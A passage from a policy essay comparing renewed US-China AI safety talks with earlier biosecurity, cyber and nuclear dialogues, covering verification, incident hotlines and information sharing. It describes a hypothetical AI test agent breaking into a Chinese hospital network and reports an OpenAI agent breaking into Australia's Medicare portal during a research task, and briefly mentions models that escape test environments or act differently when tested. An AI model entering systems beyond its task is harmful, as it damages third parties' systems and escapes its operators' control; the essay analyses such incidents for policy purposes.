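The group's answer was to write standards for investigating accidents. A participant thought China would not let the US National Transportation Safety Board investigate an accident involving a Chinese weapon, and neither military was likely to accept an investigation led by the other. The experts therefore wanted a way for each country to trust that the other would find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. This is more realistic than a right of inspection, since NIH had a legal claim to the notebooks in Wuhan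 and never got them, but each country would still have to rely on the other's word.

AI also makes it harder to say who is behind a cyberattack. Bessent has said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. Even if investigators could prove which model an attacker used, that would not identify the attacker, because people outside China can use Chinese models too. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the governments have no shared criteria for reporting an incident and no common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

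### Can anyone verify promises?

The promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen illustrates the problem. He said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", but an outsider who saw a missile launch could not tell whether an officer had weighed the computer's recommendation for an hour or approved it in a second. The two governments would also need to agree on which actions count as major.

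The 2015 promise on commercial hacking had no verification system either, but FireEye could at least count intrusions into its customers' networks. Outsiders have no obvious way to make a similar check on a rule about how officers use software inside a command centre. Such a rule more closely resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members cannot routinely check what military laboratories do.

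Hardware might be easier to check, since advanced chips are physical goods that have to be made and sold, but the chips and their users can be in different countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities can rent in data centres abroad.

### Can they share safety knowledge without giving away capability?

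Laboratory directors can teach each other how to run a BSL-4 laboratory without revealing much that would help a weapons programme. In AI, knowledge that improves safety often improves performance too. Shanahan argued that the international community needs to get the testing of military AI right, and an American colleague added that nobody wants a weapon to do something unintended. But a more reliable weapon is also more effective, so an American officer might ask why the United States should help China build one.

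Sharing methods for testing models before release raises a similar problem. If an American company told Chinese experts how it checks whether a model can find flaws in banking software, the method could help a Chinese company catch a dangerous model before releasing it. It could also show that company what to aim for. The test results would be more sensitive than the method, because they would reveal how capable the American model is.

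Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. General advice on how to organise testing would probably qualify. Chan warned, however, that distrust could get in the way.

Each side may also want the talks partly to learn about the other. Former US officials argued in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for persuading sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to share less.

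### How fast does the subject change?

The Tianjin guidelines took five years to go from a Chinese and Pakistani proposal to a text that IAP could endorse. They probably lost little relevance in that time because they are so general. A detailed agreement on AI could be out of date much sooner.

When the Thailand group met in May 2024, DefenseScoop described language models as producing code and other material that was convincing but sometimes inaccurate. Two years later, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two American models, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. It expected Chinese models to catch up soon. The two governments appear to have held no official AI dialogue between those dates.

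The hotline that Obama and Xi promised took eleven months to open. If the AI channel takes as long, it will open in August 2027, and the incidents that officials planned for in 2026 may no longer be the most worrying ones. Edelman has heard people in Beijing say that AI is moving too fast for their government to keep up. He has heard Americans say this for years, but he thinks it is an important admission from China.

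Rapid change in AI affects some topics for talks more than others. Officials can decide now who will answer the telephone and how quickly, regardless of what models can do next year. But a list of dangerous capabilities would need frequent revision, which is a reason for experts to meet regularly.

### How much does commercial rivalry matter?

Commercial rivalry is closer to the centre of the AI talks than it was in any of the biosecurity dialogues. The same people handle trade and AI. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the trade talks, and they discussed AI safety at the same meeting in September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also mentions accusations of AI theft, which recall the old quarrel over stolen company secrets.

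The negotiators have tried to keep chip export controls separate, leaving them out of the AI discussion in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). But US chip policy has kept changing around the time of the talks. Washington had eased some controls by the May summit, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The tighter rules of 16 November came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

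China did not cancel the meeting, although it had walked out of the cyber working group over the 2014 indictment. That is mildly encouraging, but China was hosting the leaders' summit where the meeting took place, and calling it off would have been awkward. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new rules would test relations. An AI dialogue that depends on the trade negotiators could easily suffer if the trade talks fail. But these negotiators meet often and have their presidents' attention, which the nuclear experts lacked.

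### Where the subjects have merged

AI-enabled hacking and AI-assisted biology are now subjects for the AI talks. Hass said in July 2026 that AI's ability to strengthen cyberattacks and the threat to critical infrastructure were driving official interest. Bessent had already warned that AI could help people attack American banks on a large scale and urged the banks to prepare.

The Thailand group planned to take up chemical and biological weapons next. It was concerned about language models being combined with biological design tools, programs that can analyse proteins and propose new ones. These tools can help scientists find drugs, but terrorists might use them to design weapons. NTI and CACDA, by contrast, started with a biosecurity dialogue and added AI to it.

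The digital-economy teams have likewise asked both countries not to launch cyberattacks on AI data centres. Xinhua reported that AI also came up at the Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026, where the roughly 40 participants included Chinese officials and American business figures.

The older dialogues therefore cover some of the same questions as the new ones, and their participants already have useful contacts and expertise. For example, a biosecurity expert who knows her Chinese counterpart can ask how DNA suppliers should respond if an AI program designs a dangerous sequence that is not on any existing list. AI specialists would first have to learn about screening.

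Old disputes about hacking also carry over into the AI talks. The two governments can discuss criminals who use AI to break into banks without accusing each other of anything. But if Washington asks about Chinese state hackers who use AI to enter American power networks, it reopens the dispute over Volt Typhoon. The Chinese delegation at the last known CSIS–CICIR session refused to discuss military cyber operations, and Chinese delegates are unlikely to be more willing to discuss them when AI is involved.

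### Does the race for leadership make AI different?

Some people would say these comparisons miss the main point, because each government believes that leading in AI could decide which country is more powerful. China could stop stealing company secrets in 2015 without giving up anything it considered essential, but a country that slowed its AI development for safety might fear never catching up.

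Trump has given this view much support. He has said that beating China is what matters most in AI, and in September he was reluctant to add safeguards that might make the United States lose its lead. He also opposed global rules at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent sees staying ahead as a safety measure because he considers the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

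Washington allows Chinese companies to buy some H200 chips under licence, but Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own. He thinks China is many years behind.

Edelman replies that the two countries can talk without trusting each other, because both worry about what AI could do to their security. He compares this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons and still negotiated about them. Each of those governments also thought that falling behind would be disastrous.

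Both governments seem to fear losing control of AI, but they may not mean the same thing by control. Xi said that AI in general should remain under human control. Bessent spoke about military decisions, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not include the military agreement he described. The difference matters because keeping an officer in charge of a missile could help prevent an unauthorized launch but does little to stop a model from evading its developer's instructions during a test.

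A shared fear of AI can also give the two countries reasons both to cooperate and to compete. If both governments believe a badly controlled model would be a disaster, they have a reason to cooperate on testing. But if each also believes the other is the more careless developer, it has a reason to try to develop advanced models first.

The commitments made public so far would not force either side to slow AI development. The governments can warn each other about incidents, compare testing methods and keep officers in charge of major military actions while their companies build the most powerful models they can. NTI and CACDA found it easy to reject mirror life partly because nobody was making money from it. A limit on training or releasing a valuable AI model would cost much more, and the published results of the September and November meetings do not include one.

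## Which lessons carry over to AI safety talks, and which do not?

Seven pieces of advice recur in writing about the new AI talks, most of them drawn from earlier dealings with China. The advice on preparing a meeting carries over well. Starting with the threat from terrorists and criminals is still sensible, though it will cause more friction in AI than it did in biology. Keeping blame out of technical meetings will probably fail when a serious accident happens. An incident channel can pass on only what the company responsible has noticed and reported.

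### Is the comparison any good?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, makes the hopeful argument that states almost never begin with a complete set of rules for a new technology, but start with narrow, practical steps and build from there, as they did with civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. Disease surveillance is an awkward example for the US and China, though, because their health agreement lapsed in 2017 after twelve years of narrow, practical work.

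*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, argues that an AI treaty would invite cheating because nobody can tell a research programme that obeys the limits from one that breaks them. Its precedent is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history while other members complied. R Street wants Washington to talk with China but sign nothing binding.

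The history is accurate, but the argument based on it is weaker than it looks. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969 for its own reasons, so the treaty required it to give up little more. The warning is also about treaties, which neither government is proposing.

James Lewis, who organised the American side of the CSIS–CICIR talks, also rejects arms control as a model. When asked in October 2026 whether it suited AI at this stage, he answered that "the short answer is no", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, so he would discuss standards and guidelines instead. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, finds the closest parallel in China's nuclear build-up. Kimmel argues that Beijing would rather catch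 up than negotiate from behind, and may see a proposed limit on AI as a covert way to contain China.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University cares more about who writes the rules than about which precedent they follow. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes her as saying that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She wants both sides to share incident reports and testing methods on equal terms.

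### Begin with misuse by non-state actors

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Xiao, Edelman's counterpart at Tsinghua, would start with hacking and biology. The two governments could name kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary lists of AI-enabled attacks that nobody should carry out. The best precedent is the NTI–CACDA statement, which both hosts signed and whose first request concerns non-state misuse.

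Kimmel tested the idea on 13 people. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six were working on unofficial AI talks. They scored twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, once for the chance of progress and once for importance. Non-state actors, weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models and nuclear risk had the highest combined scores. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Kimmel found most of these people through his own contacts, so this is only weak evidence that people who have negotiated with China expect less progress.

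Keeping dangerous technology from non-state actors is a more contentious topic in AI than in biology because Chinese companies release almost all their models for anyone to download. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that a developer can hardly maintain its safeguards once users have their own copies. Bessent's stated aim for the talks is to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and the most direct way to do that is to stop publishing them. But MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. A supplier in biology can refuse a terrorist's order without changing its business, whereas a discussion of how to keep AI from terrorists sounds harmless but quickly leads to China's whole commercial strategy.

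The cases suggest that AI safety talks should take up biology before hacking, though none of these writers draws that conclusion. Someone planning a biological attack with a downloaded model still needs DNA, which a supplier can refuse to make, while a hacker may need nothing beyond the model.

### Settle the agenda before officials meet

American writers of different views give similar accounts of why the 2024 Geneva meeting failed. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign-policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same mismatch, as does R Street. Xiao criticizes her own side, Beijing, for not publicly setting out an agenda for the renewed talks. As a result, she writes, the Americans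 have proposed much of it.

It is harder to judge whether the lesson about agreeing on terms carries over to AI. The nuclear experts needed shared glossaries before they could have a real exchange, and Harold and colleagues expected deep division over cyberspace to continue until the two governments agreed on terminology and standards of proof. As an AI example, Kimmel writes that when Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", he might have meant protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreigners.

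Negotiating definitions can also become a way to delay. Kimmel reports the hawks' complaint that long negotiations suit Beijing because nothing changes while they last. Governments can also agree without a common vocabulary, as the US and China did in September when they set up one dialogue under two names. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while China's State Council said "in" November, so an October meeting would have fit only the White House's text.

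That slip was harmless, but a similar one about weapons might not be. In the interview that AsiaOne carried, Bessent first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" made with AI, then that AI should not act alone in "major" ones. A sensible compromise would go a little beyond what these authors propose. The two sides would immediately define the few terms that trigger a duty to act, such as "incident" or "major military action", and leave experts to debate "safety" and "control", which they can do for years without much harm.

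### Invite people with access, and assume they report back

According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October event that official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top in China". Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap": companies and universities understand the most advanced models, while governments make policy and manage crises. A delegation therefore needs people from both groups. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior party leaders. They want the US to match his rank and also send technical experts. R Street doubts that the US side has the right people, since it is led by the Treasury, which R Street thinks should not be setting technical norms for AI.

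People with access also collect information. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, one of the former American officials who value the AI talks for that reason, asked an audience in July whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials had presumably guessed that Americans used the talks this way. CSIS met with an institute affiliated with the Ministry of State Security for eight years and judged the meetings worthwhile.

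AI talks, however, carry a greater risk of passing on technical knowledge. A CICIR analyst came away from the cybersecurity sessions mostly with the American position on hacking, which Washington wanted Beijing to hear. An engineer from an AI company knows how to build the technology itself. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that technical help with safety could speed up Chinese development, much as good brakes let people drive faster. It identifies less risk in discussing risk-management frameworks, thresholds for worrying behaviour, or how to run a government safety institute.

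Singer would set a different limit on what the two sides share. He would let them compare how they organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, but not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or specialist biological knowledge they have fed into a model. He also wants the government to consult AI companies on what is safe to say.

Singer's version seems better, because participants would soon run out of things to discuss if talks were limited to frameworks. The intelligence risk is acceptable for scholars and officials, as it was in the cyber talks, but company engineers need an agreed script. Chinese researchers also face risks, and Xiao asks for meetings in third countries and some assurance that attending will not make later travel harder.

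### Keep technical exchange apart from disputes over blame

In *Can the United States and China De-Conflict in Cyberspace?*, Segal and Tang (2016) wanted the official cyber dialogue to be "insulated from political point scoring". Tang worked at CICIR, so the advice came from both sides of the most contentious channel. For AI, MacCarthy and Schonander want an exchange without bargaining, in which each government would explain what it does about a risk and neither would make its precautions depend on the other's. The exchange would exclude chips, open models and Chinese access to American models.

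Their example is the 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. They argue that each country already thought the policy wise, and that the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it.

The work on spam and the Harvard group's scenario about a third party's attack support this approach. The science academies' meetings in 2020 are evidence against it, because the series apparently stopped even though participants kept Wuhan off the agenda and had useful discussions about vaccines.

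AI safety is likely to produce more cases like Wuhan, because a technical finding about a model is often also an accusation. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database described a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a backdoor, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. American officials have considered security reviews of Chinese models. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political, and asks both governments not to announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

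Some subjects do stay technical. According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested two at the October event: how to build a test environment that a model cannot escape, and how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Engineers in both countries face these problems regardless of who is to blame for the last accident.

Discussion of the accident itself cannot leave out blame, and is better held in a separate meeting. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, comes close to this. It proposes a standing body with a procedure for reviewing incidents afterwards, modelled on the two militaries' regular consultations about safety at sea. Its subgroups would include technical officials and people from industry.

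### Set up the incident channel before anyone needs it

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published after the Geneva meeting, notes that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the Soviet embassy relied on a messenger to take its telegrams to the Western Union office.

The American record with crisis hotlines to China is discouraging. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, reviews that record. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence telephone line needs 48 hours' notice. Kimmel writes that the PLA did not connect the call when the US defence secretary tried to use that line during the 2023 balloon crisis. Ruhl gives one exception,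 in 2020, when American commanders reportedly used the line to assure the PLA that no attack was coming.

The 2015 email contact was used for more than 2,000 incidents by the Chinese count, but these were routine. This shows that technicians will often use a channel for routine matters, but not what they would do in a crisis.

Elmgren and Koh designed their channel with this in mind. Civilian agencies would run it, because military links are the first to be disrupted in a dispute. Staff would use it regularly between emergencies. Messages would be voluntary and limited to technical facts, without discussing who was responsible. For the American side, they suggest the State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI companies. The Foreign Ministry could represent the Chinese side with the Cyberspace Administration. Xiao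 would start smaller, with a named contact in each relevant agency.

### A break-in at a Chinese hospital, hour by hour

Suppose an American company asks an AI agent it is testing to research the cost of medical treatment. At 3 a.m. on a Friday in Beijing, the agent finds a flaw in a hospital's website and enters the network. The two governments have a channel like the one from 2015, with an email address in each capital and a promise of timely replies, but no deadline. The company is unusually alert and notices within an hour.

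| Hours after the break-in | Beijing / Washington | What happens | What the channel can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 a.m. Friday / 2 p.m. Thursday | The agent reads settings files and overloads the appointments system | Nothing, because nobody knows |
| 1 | 4 a.m. / 3 p.m. | The company stops the agent | Nothing, until the company tells the US government |
| 3 | 6 a.m. / 5 p.m. | A US agency emails Beijing | Deliver the time, the internet addresses and the flaw the agent used |
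| 5 | 8 a.m. / 7 p.m. | Hospital staff find the system down and American addresses in the logs | Tell them what to repair, if someone in Beijing has read the email and passed it on |
| 12 | 3 p.m. / 2 a.m. Friday | Chinese officials ask what the agent copied and demand its records | Carry the request to an office that is closed for the night |
| 24 | 3 a.m. Saturday / 2 p.m. | Rumours online blame American intelligence | Help both governments agree on a factual account, if both want one |
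| 48 | 3 a.m. Sunday / 2 p.m. Saturday | The defence telephone line becomes available, if someone gave notice at the start | Continue, if staff work at weekends |

The email sent in the third hour helps a great deal, because the hospital can close the security hole that morning and Beijing learns from the Americans whose agent it was before its own investigators find out. But the email cannot prove that the break-in was an accident, since a Chinese official who suspects spies would expect them to send the same message. The company's records might show whether it was an accident, but the channel gives Beijing no right to see them, just as NIH could not get the notebooks from Wuhan.

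The order of events matters too. If the Americans write first, they answer the most awkward question before Beijing asks it. If the hospital finds the intruder first, Beijing will begin by asking who it was, but Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel. Their definition of an incident covers only events that need an urgent, large-scale response, so it might exclude this case. A quieter agent that only read files would not qualify. Both gaps would be easy to fix, but they appear only when one applies the rules to a case.

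The bigger problem is that the company in this example noticed within an hour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in the Australian parliament to work out how long OpenAI's Medicare break-in went unreported. OpenAI's agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It failed to get private data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time.

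OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day, and they opened it at 2.12 p.m. on the 11th. They confirmed the flaw on the 15th. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based largely on the Guardian's reporting.

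OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. The Australians then took 12 days to reply. A good channel between governments would have cut those 12 days to hours, but it could not have shortened the first 83, because no government knew about the break-in yet.

With the same delay, the email to Beijing would arrive in the twelfth week instead of the third hour. The hospital might have found the break-in long before then, and China could have spent weeks believing that an American agency had attacked its patients. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI has said it waited so that it could give a full account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI was dealing with a friendly government, whereas a company whose agent had entered a Chinese hospital would probably also want its lawyers to decide whether it could write to Beijing at all.

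Elmgren and Koh admit that neither country has good domestic reporting of AI incidents, but they think it would be a mistake to wait for it. They are right that the channel would take few resources. Judging by the Medicare evidence, though, a rule requiring American companies to tell their own government within a day or two of finding a break-in would save far more time than the channel, and better monitoring would save even more.

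### Expect others to close the deal

Few people who run unofficial talks claim that the talks can settle anything. Edelman told Brookings that participants in such a dialogue can never claim more access than those in an official one and should hope to contribute better ideas. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, calls unofficial talks valuable but says that "there is no substitute" for governments dealing with each other directly.

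People disagree about whether pressure helps the two governments reach agreement. After studying the cyber dispute, Harold and colleagues advised Washington to press Beijing to negotiate and to offer it something in return. The threat of sanctions before the 2015 summit fits their advice. Bessent has tried similar pressure in AI, floating sanctions on Chinese companies after Americans accused them of copying the abilities of US models. Xiao writes that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards, and she fears that such steps could wreck the dialogue. But Beijing did not call off the Shenzhen meeting over the new chip rules, and as a Chinese scholar who wants the talks to succeed, Xiao would warn against such steps in any case.

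Pressure would probably achieve less on AI than it did on cybersecurity. In 2015 Xi gave up a kind of cyber theft that may have been worth little to him. He is unlikely to give up progress in AI to avoid sanctions, particularly if he believes they are meant to slow China down. Pressure might produce another narrow promise, for instance on copying models, but it would be just as hard to prove whether China was keeping it.

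Shared fear looks more promising. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. In May, CICIR published an essay that cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast the risks were growing, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*. For years, CICIR's delegations had answered American complaints about hacking with their own. Elmgren and Koh add that roughly equal worry would have a practical benefit, because if both governments want the channel for their own protection, neither can demand a concession for agreeing to it.

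### Do not count meetings as results

Governments sometimes want to hold talks without acting on them. Kimmel suggests they may do this to add an item to a thin list of summit results, to look responsible, or to delay binding rules. Harold and colleagues found that Chinese officials and scholars treated cyber talks mainly as a way to soothe American irritation. The healthcare dialogue has met ten times, and its participants have repeated some of the same requests.

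China Daily reports that Sheehan would nonetheless count a regular, structured dialogue as a meaningful outcome of the next round. That standard is fair for the first year, since the previous official attempt ended after one meeting, but it would be a poor one by the fifth year.

By then an outsider should be able to ask more specific questions. Who answers the incident channel in each capital, and at what hours? How long did it take to get a reply to the last test message? Has any company changed a safety test because of something it learned from the other country? Nobody in this debate has proposed this exact list, but it follows from the cyber case, where outsiders learned more from the number of messages sent through the email contact than from the number of ministerial meetings. In mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes, the governments had not yet said publicly who would staff the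 new channel or what would happen after an alert.
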